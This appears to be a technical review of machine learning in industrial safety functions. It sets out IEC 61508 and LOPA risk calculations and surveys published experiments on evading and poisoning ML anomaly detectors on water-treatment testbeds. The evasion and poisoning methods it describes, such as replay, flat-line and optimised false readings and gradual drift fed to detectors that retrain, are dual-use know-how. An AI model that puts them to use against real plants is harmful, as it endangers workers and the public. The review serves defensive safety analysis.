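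That second assumption is reasonable for a PLC that diverts milk below 72 °C. The program makes one decision, and tests just above and just below the limit exercise both outcomes. According to TR 5469, conventional software is efficient to test because the structure of the problem corresponds to some degree with the structure of the code, and most models built from data lack this correspondence. Testing every input isn't feasible either. A detector that reads 20 sensors, each with 100 distinguishable values, has 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible inputs at a single moment, even ignoring how readings change over time. TR 5469 does let engineers follow the existing safety standards for models whose parameters they can read and check, as they often can with a simple linear function.

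### Why a model under attack has no failure rate

Suppose one electronic channel operates the dairy's diversion device. The channel can fail without anyone noticing until a test reveals the fault or cold milk arrives and the device does not divert it. Safety engineers use the term "demand" for an occasion when the device has to act, and they want to know the average probability that it will fail on demand.

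Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between tests. The usual formulas assume that λ is constant, which Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, express as exponentially distributed times to failure. A device that has run for five years is then no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The probability that a channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. A demand can come at any point between tests, so the engineer averages λt from 0 to T and gets λT/2. The single-channel formula in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also includes repair times and reduces to λT/2 when these are negligible.

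With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (T = 8,760 hours), the result is

10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044,

or about one failure in 230 demands. This falls in the range for safety integrity level 2. Testing every six months would halve the figure, because a hidden fault would have less time to matter.

The formula describes a device that works until something breaks and then stays broken until a test finds the fault. An attacker who evades a model breaks nothing, so the model would pass its annual test, fail on the attacker's input, and pass the same test the next day. An engineer who estimated λ from the tests would get zero, even though the model might fail nearly every time the attacker tried. More frequent tests wouldn't help, since there is no hidden fault for them to find.

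An engineer could measure errors per input instead of per hour. Suppose an anomaly detector catches all 3,000 upsets in a set of independent test cases. A standard rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of cases, gives 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than about 1 upset in 1,000. That is nominally better than the diversion device. But the bound applies only to upsets of the kind that the test set represents, and TR 5469 lists similarity between test data and production data as a key assumption of such statistics.

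An attacker can violate the assumption that failures are random by choosing inputs that cause them. Many trained models are deterministic, so a given input always produces the same answer, and failures appear random only because the inputs vary. If a detector misses one ordinary upset in a million, ordinary operation will almost never expose the weakness, but an attacker who finds that case can use it repeatedly. A laboratory can measure how often a particular attack succeeds against a particular detector, but the result depends as much on the attacker's knowledge and access as on the detector, so it is not a property of the equipment as the failure rate λ is.

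Engineers usually improve an unreliable channel by adding another. If either of two channels can divert the milk, the 61508 Association's formula simplifies, with the same neglect of repair times, to

(1 − β)²(λT)²/3 + βλT/2,

where β is the share of failures that hit both channels at once. With β = 0.1 and the figures above, the probability of failure on demand falls from 0.0044 to about 0.0005. With β = 1 it is back at 0.0044, and the extra channel has achieved nothing.

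Two neural networks trained on the same plant data may be close to that extreme under attack, because attacks often transfer between models. TR 5469 reports that even a varied group of models does not always resist them. It suggests several kinds of diversity, such as different training data, development teams and sensors. Different sensors are probably the most useful of these against an attacker who falsifies readings, because models that share an instrument receive the same false readings.

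### When one cause disables several safeguards

Dependence between safeguards matters even more in LOPA. Suppose a plant expects a dangerous upset 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An alarm from a detector should prompt the operator to step in, and this safeguard fails 0.1 of the time. An automatic shutdown comes next and fails 0.01 of the time. The expected accident frequency is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ a year,

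or one accident in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that the detector is an ML model and that the cause of the upset can also blind it. Someone falsifies a temperature reading, the controller responds by cutting the steam, and the detector sees the same false temperature and stays silent. The detector's failure probability is no longer 0.1 but 1, and the result becomes

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ a year.

The plant's accident frequency is ten times the documented figure. Even if only one upset in ten has a cause of this kind, the frequency is nearly double that figure, at 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

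A careful analyst would not count a conventional alarm as independent protection if it shared a sensor with the failed controller. An ordinary fault in that sensor could make both fail, even without an attacker. Shared sensors are harder to notice with ML. An anomaly detector typically takes in many readings, including those the controllers use, but it looks independent when a drawing shows it as a separate box on a separate server.

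An attacker may be able to disable the automatic shutdown as well. Jamieson et al. (2023), in *HVA_CPS proposal*, use the term "hazardous vulnerability" for a weakness that lets an attacker manipulate control and protection together, creating a hazard and preventing the protection from responding. In their example, a synchroniser must bring a generator into step with the grid before connecting it. If the generator connects out of step, large currents flow and the resulting forces can wreck the shaft. A protection relay normally prevents this by disconnecting the generator when the current exceeds a threshold. The attacker raises the threshold, then reprograms the synchroniser to connect the generator out of step. The example involves no ML, but it is a limiting case of the LOPA calculation, because every safeguard that the attacker controls has a failure probability of 1.

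Some safeguards still work when attackers control a plant's computers. Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2021), in *Outage and asset damage triggered by malicious manipulation of the control system*, distinguish active safeguards, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, from passive ones, such as pressure relief valves and burst disks. The attackers can manipulate only the active ones. A relief valve opens because of the pressure itself, so a false pressure reading doesn't affect it.

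### Why attacks do not fit frequencies

Even the corrected figure of 10⁻³ is based on an upset happening about once a decade. Such frequencies describe events whose timing is unrelated to the state of the safeguards, such as a pump wearing out. But an attacker with access to maintenance records can wait until the shutdown system is under repair. The attacker can also repeat a successful attack, perhaps at several plants with the same equipment, or try something else after a failure.

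The number of past attacks is a poor guide to the likelihood of future ones. Ten years without an attack may mean that a dairy's defences are good, or that nobody was interested in attacking it, and someone could become interested within a week.

Safety studies can also discard the scenarios that attackers would choose. A team may reasonably ignore three valves moving the wrong way at once, because three independent faults are very unlikely to coincide, but an intruder with access to the controller could cause this with three commands. Iaiani and colleagues warn that a safety study may have excluded some combinations of deviations as unlikely. They also note that some dangerous states it describes cannot be caused through the control system, so using the study's worst case can overstate the threat.

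Their own method reverses HAZOP by starting from an event such as a loss of containment and working back to the manipulations that could cause it. When they applied it to an offshore gas compression platform, they found that manipulating a few components, or even one, could cause severe events. They assumed the attacker had already defeated every network defence, so the finding concerns what the physical plant allows, not how likely an attack is.

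An owner may still want a rough probability of an attack in the coming year, if only to set a budget. Multiplying it by the failure probabilities from the safety study would be a mistake, because those describe how safeguards perform in accidental upsets, and an attacker who causes an upset also plans how to get past the safeguards. Jamieson et al. instead favour measuring the lowest level of attacker sophistication that could cause a given level of harm. VDMA's points for time, skill and equipment measure something similar, although its guide converts the total into a "likelihood".

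### Accidental and deliberate failures

Models also fail without an attacker, and safety engineers have made more progress on these failures. TR 5469 describes two gradual ones. In data drift, live inputs move away from the training data, for instance after a technician replaces a sensor with a new type that has a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the correct output changes even if the inputs look the same. For example, a model that calculates how close a worker may stand to a machine becomes wrong when the owner speeds the machine up. A model can also fail suddenly under conditions absent from its training data.

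Engineers can compare live inputs with the training data, switch to a conventional controller when the inputs look unfamiliar, and retrain the model. They can also match the test data to the hazard analysis, so that each hazardous situation it lists has enough test cases, with enough variety among them.

The same measures are weaker against a deliberate attack. An attacker who knows that a monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs will try to keep the altered readings inside the familiar range. Retraining, a standard response to drift, can expose the model to poisoned records.

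TR 5469 discusses evasion and poisoning. It cites experiments in which stickers on objects misled a model, and it names defences that other researchers later defeated. It advises engineers to evaluate how an attack would affect safety and to consider who the attackers and victims might be. It accepts that protection may sometimes be unnecessary if the only possible victims are the possible attackers. That exception would cover a worker who tricks the guard on their own machine, but not an intruder who endangers a whole shift. A note limits the document to achieving functional safety in the presence of an AI-specific threat, and excludes how to control the malicious action itself.

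The car industry separates safety from security in a similar way. In July 2026, ISO began a working draft to revise ISO 21448, its standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions perform inadequately. The draft excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. This division is sensible as long as security analysts cover what safety engineers leave out. But both teams may miss an attack on an ML component in a plant, because it can pass every access check and also fall outside the safety team's scope.

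### Where the standards stand

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published on 8 January 2024, is still current. It is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. A joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees is writing its successor, the TS 22440 series, which has one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. All three parts and the third edition of IEC 61508 were unfinished in May 2026, according to *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026), a presentation that the secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation gave in a personal capacity. ISO/IEC had closed comments on a committee draft of the examples in April.

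The series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI systems, and the use of AI to design safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says the part with examples includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. That is broader than the note in TR 5469, but probably well short of a method. DIN, the German body, describes the requirements as a companion to existing functional safety standards, so IEC 61508 and its calculations will stay in use.

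Belliardi considers cyber security standardisation for AI-heavy manufacturing more urgent than the corresponding safety work, and further behind. He adds that probabilistic behaviour makes risk hard to quantify, that engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident, and that testing is still at an early stage. His remarks cover autonomous agents as well as ML models, so they apply less closely to a small fixed detector. The IEC is also working on a separate project to bridge safety and security requirements, which he calls "a challenge by itself".

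### Keeping ML out of safety functions

Many safety engineers would answer that none of this matters if ML stays out of safety functions. Some functional safety standards already forbid AI there, as TR 5469 acknowledges, and the agencies behind the December 2025 guidance oppose letting language models make safety decisions. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a conventional device with its own sensor and a fixed limit, and they can test its behaviour. With such a device in place, the model can optimise or advise without restriction, and the device catches its mistakes.

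This is good advice for most plants today, but that may change. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in a mailing-list post titled *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that anyone defending AI in a safety function now would have to explain why they took the risk. He could imagine a future in which engineers instead have to explain why they left out AI that would have prevented an accident.

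An ML model can raise the risk even when it is kept out of the safety function. TR 5469 has a category for AI that affects a safety function indirectly, such as a technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. The diversion device has a failure probability of 0.0044, so at 0.1 demands a year, the expected frequency of underheated milk getting through is 0.00044 a year. If an attacker manipulates an ML optimiser into causing one upset a year, the frequency rises to roughly 0.0044 a year without any tampering with the device. This estimate assumes that the attacker cannot tell when the device is out of order. If demands are still more frequent, the simple multiplication overstates the risk, and IEC 61508 uses a different measure.

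Extra demands on a safety system do harm even when it works every time. Each shutdown reduces production, and Iaiani and colleagues point out that attackers can use active safeguards to cause the disruption they want. Frequent trips may also tempt staff to bypass the safety device.

Engineers can put a conventional limiter around the model so that it can only choose setpoints within a safe range. TR 5469 describes this arrangement and notes that simple limits can be so restrictive that the model only imitates the limiter, and the owner loses the benefit of using a model. More elaborate limits change with the state of the process, but they need trustworthy measurements. A limiter that reads the same falsified sensor as the model will allow a dangerous setpoint.

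A model can also affect safety through operators. LOPA often counts a person's response to an alarm as a protection layer, commonly with a failure probability of 0.1. If that person relies on an ML detector to notice problems, the layer depends on ML even if the design documents don't mention it. An operator who hears no alarm may cancel a manual check that would have found the cold milk. Putting a person in charge of the model does not necessarily solve this. TR 5469 warns that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add new risks. Its example is a driver who takes over from a car that is rightly being cautious, not knowing that there is black ice on the road. An attacker who falsifies the model's advice can mislead operators who trust it, or trigger false alarms until they ignore it.

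## Experiments on evasion

If an operator relies on an anomaly detector, an attacker has a reason to keep it from raising an alarm. Researchers have tried to do this in experiments, mostly on a simulated water network or on two small water plants that a Singapore university built for security research.

### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Engineers train it on readings from normal operation, usually with a narrow middle layer that cannot hold every reading separately, so the network has to learn how the readings vary together. In the dairy, it would learn that opening the steam valve further goes with warmer milk at a given flow. It reproduces ordinary readings closely but makes larger errors on unfamiliar combinations, such as an open valve and cold milk.

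The detector measures how badly. For n readings, where xᵢ is a reading and x̂ᵢ the network's reconstruction of it, the error is

ε = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

The detector raises an alarm when ε exceeds a threshold θ. In one widely used design, θ is the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. The detector also averages ε over a short window so that a single noisy moment does not trigger an alarm.

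Suppose the dairy's detector reads four sensors, all scaled from 0 to 1, with θ = 0.001. On a normal day the four reconstructions are off by 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, and ε is 0.00045. An intruder then cuts the steam. The temperature is now 0.10 away from its reconstruction, so ε rises to 0.00285 and the alarm sounds. If the other three errors stayed the same, the intruder could silence the alarm with any false temperature reading whose error was below about 0.051. In practice the other errors would change too, because the network computes every reconstruction from all the readings, so a false temperature also changes the reconstruction of the valve reading.

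### Evasion as a constrained problem

For an autoencoder, evasion means finding a change δ to the readings x such that

ε(x + δ) ≤ θ, with δᵢ = 0 for every sensor the attacker does not control.

The altered readings also have to stay within each sensor's normal range and change over time in ways the process could produce. The attacker has to find them before the next reading is due, which may be a second away.

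In image experiments, an attacker usually makes tiny changes to many pixels so that a person notices nothing. An attacker in a plant controls only a few sensors but can change each reading a great deal, provided the result fits the rest of the process. A person may not notice even a large change, because whether a flow reading is right depends on the state of the whole plant. The attacker must also make each false reading follow from the last, which isn't necessary with a single image.

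### Hiding an attack with a few sensors

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on an autoencoder of this kind, tested on two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water network and has 43 signals, sampled every 15 minutes. WADI comes from a real water distribution testbed, and the experiments used 82 of its signals, sampled every second. Both datasets contain a long stretch of normal operation and a set of staged attacks. Without concealment, the detector's recall (the share of moments during attacks that it flags) was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI. It also wrongly flagged about 1% of normal moments, or about 14 minutes a day.

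The team compared three attackers:

- A replay attacker records normal readings and plays them back during the attack.
- A white-box attacker knows the detector completely. This attacker adjusts one reading at a time, starting with the one that contributes the largest error, until ε falls below θ or the attempts run out.
- A black-box attacker knows only the general type of detector. This attacker eavesdrops on normal traffic, trains a separate autoencoder on it, and passes the abnormal readings through that network so that they come out looking normal.

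Replay worked well when the attacker controlled every signal. It cut recall to 0 on BATADAL and 0.07 on WADI without any knowledge of the detector, while the black-box method cut it only to 0.14 and 0.31. Replay did much worse when the attacker controlled only some of the signals. Replaying 25 of BATADAL's 43 signals raised recall to 0.94, because the replayed readings contradicted the genuine ones. The optimised attacks avoided this problem. By changing 4 of WADI's 82 signals, the white-box attacker cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

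The researchers chose those four signals as the best possible set by first running the attack without restrictions and noting which signals it changed most often. They also tested a more realistic intruder who has taken over one PLC and can falsify only the signals connected to it. On WADI this intruder cut recall to 0.12 with full knowledge of the detector and to 0.36 without that knowledge. On BATADAL recall fell to 0.34 in both cases.

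A recall of 0.12 means that the detector flagged 12% of the moments under attack, not 12% of the attacks. If those alarms were spread evenly, the operator might still have received at least one during every attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter test, in which the attacker succeeds only if the detector raises no alarm during the whole attack.

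The experiments used recordings from SWaT, a water treatment testbed at the same university as WADI. The recordings cover 36 staged attacks over four days. The detector was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which predicts the next reading from earlier ones. It raises an alarm when the total gap between prediction and measurement over ten readings exceeds a threshold. Evasion is difficult because each false reading changes the prediction with which the next one is compared. Ordinary optimisation methods often made the attack less effective, so it needed a method that searches for a suitable step size each time.

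The same feature lets an attacker with a copy of the model compute its next prediction and send that back as the next reading, so that a controlled sensor always matches the prediction. This requires no knowledge of the plant's physics, but it does not reliably prevent alarms on the sensors that the attacker does not control. For those, Zizzo and colleagues optimised the false data over the whole attack, which requires a model of how the plant will behave.

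SWaT has 34 attacks if each of two back-to-back pairs is counted as one. The LSTM detected 24 of these when it monitored 12 continuous sensors, and the researchers hid 23 of the 24 by falsifying an average of 2.87 sensors per attack. When it also monitored pumps and valves, for a total of 26 signals, it detected 29 attacks, and the researchers hid 27 by falsifying an average of 3.74 signals. In one attack on a tank, four sensors triggered alarms, and falsifying a single level sensor cleared all four.

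These experiments assume a well-informed attacker, whose model of the plant is the recording of what is about to happen, without the random sensor noise. To test a slightly less informed attacker, the researchers trained a second detector on the same data with the same architecture and reused the false readings they had prepared for the first. The readings still worked in 18 of 23 cases with continuous sensors and 15 of 27 with all signals. Retraining a detector would therefore stop only some prepared attacks, but a real intruder would probably know less than this one did.

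### Detectors that accept a flat line

*No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested whether an attacker needs this sophistication to evade four published detectors that do not use deep learning. The attacker had only recordings of normal operation and replaced the real readings with old readings, random noise around the sensor's average, or the average itself, held constant throughout the attack.

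Three of the four detectors failed. PASAD, which learns the typical shape of one sensor's signal, monitored a tank level in SWaT, and its recall fell from 0.63 to 0.06. The recall of a second detector, which forecasts a single pressure sensor, fell from 0.28 to 0. The third mines data for rules about how signals relate. Its recall on BATADAL fell from 0.47 to nearly zero, and falsifying 4 of 43 signals was enough to reduce it to about 0.01. It failed because many of its rules apply when something happens, such as a pump starting. Flat readings show no such events, so no rule is broken.

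The fourth detector, a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of data), used readings from three sensors together at two moments 100 time steps apart. It kept a recall of 1.00 against flat lines and noise. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it without the second moment, it still detected every undisguised attack, but a flat line at each sensor's median reduced its recall to 0. Removing the comparison between sensors had a similar effect. Detectors with nearly identical scores on ordinary test data thus performed very differently under attack. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), which mainly concerns corrupted training data, also concludes from the earlier experiments that good detection on clean data should not be treated as evidence of robustness.

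The study has weaknesses. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, and they could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on SWaT or WADI. A detector with a recall of 0.28 already misses most attacks, so evasion cannot lower its recall much. The detector that resisted monitored three sensors in a simulation, and replaying all three defeated it. Erba and Tippenhauer also point out that a human operator would easily notice the false signals, so the attack works best where nobody is watching the trend on a screen.

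Later work shows how much such a result depends on the attack. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulated an intruder who uses a learned model of a fluoridation process to hide changes in dosing. PASAD performed better than CUSUM, a conventional test that adds up deviations over time. An owner who read only that comparison would choose PASAD, even though a constant signal can fool it.

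### Classifiers that learn from known attacks

Some intrusion detectors learn from labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams et al., 2020) tests two of these on data from a small power-system testbed with 128 features, mostly electrical measurements plus some log entries. The attacker has the full dataset but does not know the classifier, so they train their own neural network, find the features that most affect its decisions, alter those features in the attack records, and try the altered records on the two detectors.

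The reported drop in F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine, was 16 percentage points for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and 20 for a single decision tree. The figures for the random forest are not quite consistent, since its score fell from 0.67 before the attack to 0.57 at worst, a drop of 10 points. Many settings of the attack improved the random forest's performance, so the attacker would have had to find an effective setting without testing it on the target.

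The larger problem is that the method did not require the altered records to be possible. It could change any feature, and in one example it raised a voltage angle from 0.76 to 1.00 on the scaled range while leaving related measurements almost unchanged. A real grid might never produce such a record, and an attacker with access to one relay could not create it. Anthi and colleagues show that the classifiers are sensitive to altered data, but not that an intruder could evade them.

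They also tried a defence, adversarial training, which adds altered records to the training data. The scores rose to 0.76 and 0.80, both higher than before the attack. This suggests that the classifiers learned something about the test data, because the added records were a sample of the altered test data. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, applied the same attack method to SWaT and reported 95% accuracy after adversarial training. But they made the training samples from the same attack recordings they later used for testing. About 88% of those recordings are normal operation, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 88%.

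Erba and colleagues point out that adversarial training does not apply directly to autoencoders, because autoencoders are trained only on data from normal operation, without examples of attacks.

| Study | Data | Detector | Attacker's knowledge | Signals falsified | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues | WADI recordings | Autoencoder | Full | 4 of 82, the best choice | Recall 0.68 to 0.12 |
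| Erba and colleagues | WADI recordings | Autoencoder | General type only | Those on one PLC | Recall 0.68 to 0.36 |
| Zizzo and colleagues | SWaT recordings | LSTM | Full, plus a model of the plant | 3.74 of 26 on average | 29 attacks detected, then 2 |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | SWaT recordings | PASAD | Normal readings only | The one it watches | Recall 0.63 to 0.06 |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | SWaT simulation | Support vector machine | Normal readings only | All 3, with a flat line | Recall 1.00, unchanged |
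| Anthi and colleagues | Power testbed recordings | Random forest | Dataset but not the classifier | Any of 128 features | F1 score 0.67 to 0.57 |

### When the controller receives the false reading too

One experiment favoured the defender. In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) found that an attacker could evade their neural networks only by giving up the intended physical effect. They concluded that networks trained on data governed by the laws of physics are more trustworthy than others.

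The contradiction with Erba and Zizzo comes mostly from differences in what the attacker can do. Zizzo and colleagues explain that Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker could not send one set of readings to the detector and another to the PLC, so the same false data had to deceive both. Even with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states, that attacker found no effective attack.

The dairy example shows why this is hard. An intruder on the wire between the temperature sensor and the PLC reports 75 °C while the milk is at 68 °C, so the PLC closes the steam valve a little. The detector receives the same 75 °C reading while the valve is closing, and the combination looks wrong. To evade the detector, the intruder has to report a colder temperature that fits the closing valve. But the PLC responds to a colder reading by opening the valve, which warms the milk again.

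An intruder who sits between the PLC and the supervisory system has no such conflict. The PLC keeps the real readings or obeys the intruder's commands, and only the detector receives false readings. Erba and Zizzo both assume an intruder in this position. An owner therefore needs to know where the detector gets its data. If some readings reached it without passing through the PLC, an intruder in the PLC would face something closer to the harder problem.

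### Work since 2025

Most evasion experiments hide an anomaly that the attacker has already caused. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick et al., 2026) instead studies an attacker who wants to make a second model produce a wrong result without alerting the detector that checks its inputs. The experiments used 17 channels of recordings from a hydraulic test rig. Other models estimated the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, and the attacker wanted a worn part to look healthier than it was.

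The detector caught 82.8% of random disturbances to a single channel. But across sets of one to four channels, it had a blind spot for 64.7% of the combinations of channel set and task. In a blind spot, an attacker can shift the model's conclusion without changing the detector's output, at least for small changes. Some blind spots exist because the attacker has more controls than the detector has checks. For example, an attacker who can scale and shift three channels has six controls, so if the detector checks only four combinations of readings, the attacker can adjust the six controls in some way that leaves all four checks unchanged. A version of the detector that checked all 85 features it computed had no blind spots.

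To compare weak points that are not completely blind, they define a margin

Γ = min ‖Jb‖ subject to u·b = 1,

where b is the attacker's set of changes, J describes how the detector responds to them and u how the second model responds. Γ is the least evidence that the attacker must show the detector for one unit of harm. If the detector responds fully to one control and only a hundredth as strongly to another, a conclusion that depends on the first has a margin of 1, and one that depends equally on the second has a margin of 0.01.

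The blind spots overstate what an attacker can achieve, since a real attack is not infinitely small. Chebolu and colleagues searched for attacks that worked against the full system and found them in 94 of 680 test cases (14%). Two newer learned detectors, GDN and TranAD, had no exact blind spots, but in each round of training 24 to 39 of 128 combinations were still vulnerable. Defenders can use the margin, Γ, to decide what to check first. The first ten cases checked in order of Γ included a median of four real weaknesses, compared with none in random order. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly the second model responds to each set of channels, did about as well.

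Other recent studies change the attacker's methods. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) changes when network observations reach the detector but not their values, so authenticating the values would not be enough to stop the attack. *Baiting AI* (2026) trains an attack policy to choose actions and timing that keep the chance of detection low. It reports that the policy evades several kinds of deep neural network, but the experiments set one learned system against others and do not involve an intruder in a working plant.

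Inspection cameras are closer to the original image experiments. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) survey 101 studies in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*. They list physical patches among the methods that have deceived the neural networks commonly used for image recognition. They also describe an attack on sensor and actuator data that uses a rule checker to keep the altered values physically possible, which addresses the main weakness of the Anthi experiment. For defence, they describe neural networks trained with physical equations, which could make implausible readings easier to notice. These networks would need testing against the same attackers before an owner could rely on them for that.

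### What recordings from testbeds can show

Most of this evidence comes from SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, which are all water systems. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) observes that researchers tend to adapt public attack recordings into a small number of stealthy attacks on particular detectors. Successes against several detectors on SWaT are therefore not fully independent evidence. Refineries and boilers have different physics and sensors, so their signals might be harder or easier to falsify consistently.

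Recordings also stop being valid once an attacker falsifies a reading that the PLC uses, because the plant then behaves differently. They are adequate for testing an attacker who deceives only the detector, since the process then carries on as recorded, but poor for testing one who has to deceive the PLC too. They also leave out the operator, who might notice a strange sound or walk over to look at a gauge.

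Erba and colleagues went furthest towards a live test. They installed their detector on the running WADI testbed with 62 sensors and caused five physical disturbances lasting between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of them, but none when false sensor readings concealed them. The black-box method computed each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, and samples were ten seconds apart, which is good evidence that speed is no obstacle. But the team simulated the false readings instead of intercepting and changing sensor data on the network. They also gave the attacker access to every signal, and plain replay tends to work with that much access too. During seven hours of normal operation, the detector produced two false alarms of ten minutes each. Operators who hear a false alarm every few hours may start to ignore them, which would reduce an attacker's need for concealment.

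### Would an intruder bother?

Optimised evasion is useful when the attacker controls some of the detector's inputs but cannot get at the detector itself, as with an intruder who has compromised one PLC. All of these attackers are already on the control network, and those with more access have simpler options. An intruder who can rewrite readings between a PLC and the supervisory system can often also send commands to the valves or stop the PLC. An intruder who controls the detector's server could raise the threshold or mute the alarm. An intruder who controls every signal can replay old readings, which worked better than the learned attack in Erba's tests.

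Hiding from a detector is worthwhile only if the damage takes longer than the response. Suppose the staff need ten minutes from an alarm to a shutdown. An attack that does its damage in five minutes gains nothing from evading the detector, but one that wears out a pump over three weeks depends on it. Erba and Tippenhauer expect attackers to choose stealth so that they can do more damage over time and cover their tracks. Their example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges while replaying normal readings to the supervisory system. Stuxnet supports the argument about slow damage, but it did not have to evade an ML detector.

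Independent safeguards limit what concealment can achieve. The dairy's diversion device has its own sensor and sends underheated milk back whether or not the detector is working, so an intruder who wants that milk to reach customers gains little by evading the detector alone. Concealment is more useful for attacks that cause slow wear, wasted energy or poor quality, since there may be no shutdown device that monitors for these.

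The objection is weakest when the attacker doesn't need to issue a harmful command. In the attack that Chebolu and colleagues studied, the damage occurs because staff believe the model and postpone a repair. Someone who calibrates two of the sensors could cause that without controlling a valve.

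## Experiments on poisoning

Evasion is hard for an intruder whose false readings go to both the PLC and the detector. Such an intruder can instead use poisoning to change the detector's model of normal behavior before carrying out the attack.

Bad data can reach an industrial model while it is running or before it goes into service. Many detectors retrain online on new readings, which an intruder can falsify gradually. Other models learn offline from an archive, typically a historian export, which may contain records that somebody planted or accidentally mislabelled.

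### Drift fed to a detector that retrains

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studies an intruder who has replaced, reprogrammed or physically influenced one sensor but cannot enter the network beyond the PLC. The detector is an autoencoder that retrains on recent readings that raised no alarm. The intruder knows the model completely, including when it retrains, and wants to get one planned attack past the detector. For example, the sensor could report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the PLC keeps filling the tank until it overflows.

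The team scaled each signal so that its normal range ran from −0.5 to 0.5. At each moment the detector took the largest gap between any signal and its reconstruction, and raised an alarm if that gap stayed above a threshold τ throughout a short window. The default τ was 0.2, a fifth of the normal range, which would be 4 °C for a dairy thermometer that usually reads between 60 and 80 °C.

Written as an optimisation problem, the intruder looks for poisoned data P that

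minimise L(A, w), where w are the weights after training on D ∪ P,

subject to g(P) ≤ τ and g(V) ≤ τ.

D is the clean training data, A is the planned attack, V is a set of normal readings, L is the reconstruction error, and g is the gap that the detector compares with τ. The conditions on g require that neither the poison nor ordinary operation triggers an alarm.

The team tried two ways of solving this. Interpolation moves the false readings partway from normal towards the planned attack, lets the detector learn them, and then moves them further. In the dairy, the detector might first accept milk reported as slightly too warm, then accept a larger error after retraining. The back-gradient method works backwards through the training process to estimate how changing the poisoned readings would alter the finished model.

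The tests used seven of SWaT's staged attacks, each of which falsified a tank level, and small models of the three or four signals around each tank. The models read 2 to 30 consecutive measurements at a time. Across the 28 combinations of attack and sequence length, interpolation succeeded in 25 and the back-gradient method in 20. Interpolation often needed just one poisoned stretch of data with the shortest sequences, but its successful attacks needed 5 to 39 with the longest.

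This reversed the finding of *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), in which an autoencoder trained on the same dataset resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. That paper concluded that plant detectors are more robust to poisoning than image or malware classifiers. Neither result seems to hold for autoencoders in general. The 2021 figures come from small models, and the team simulated the attacks by altering normal recordings because it did not know the true tank levels during the real attacks.

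*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to BATADAL and WADI. Interpolation succeeded on BATADAL at every sequence length, and on WADI at every length except the longest, where the back-gradient method worked.

### What holds the intruder back

Making the detector accept a larger falsification takes more poisoned data. On artificial sine-wave signals, many attacks needed several times as much poisoned data as the original training set contained. Poisoning for that long gives operators more time to notice, and natural changes in the process may undo its effect. The detector's design can also limit the attack: the tested detector cannot output values outside −1 to 1, so no amount of poisoned data will teach it to expect a reading far beyond that range.

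Each step took 28 to 84 seconds on a rented server, and the team allowed up to 300 steps, so an attack could take up to about seven hours. The team considers this too slow for real-time poisoning, but an intruder would have enough time if the model were retrained weekly.

The attacker's knowledge of the target model matters more. In 2022 the team used artificial signals to test whether poison prepared on one model worked on others. Changing the training algorithm did not reliably stop the attack. The team reports transfer rates of 40% and 28% for two alternative algorithms, but its detailed results show that 13 and 9 of 16 successful attacks carried over, or 81% and 56%. The lower percentages seem to come from counting each of the 16 attacks twice. The poison failed in all 70 settings against a convolutional network, which has a different architecture, but it still weakened that network's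 response to the attack by a comparable amount.

These tests leave out the plant's reaction to a false reading. To include it, Kravchik and colleagues simulated the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 controllers. In the simulation, an intruder falsified one sensor's readings to force a safety shutdown elsewhere in the plant, some time after the tampering ended.

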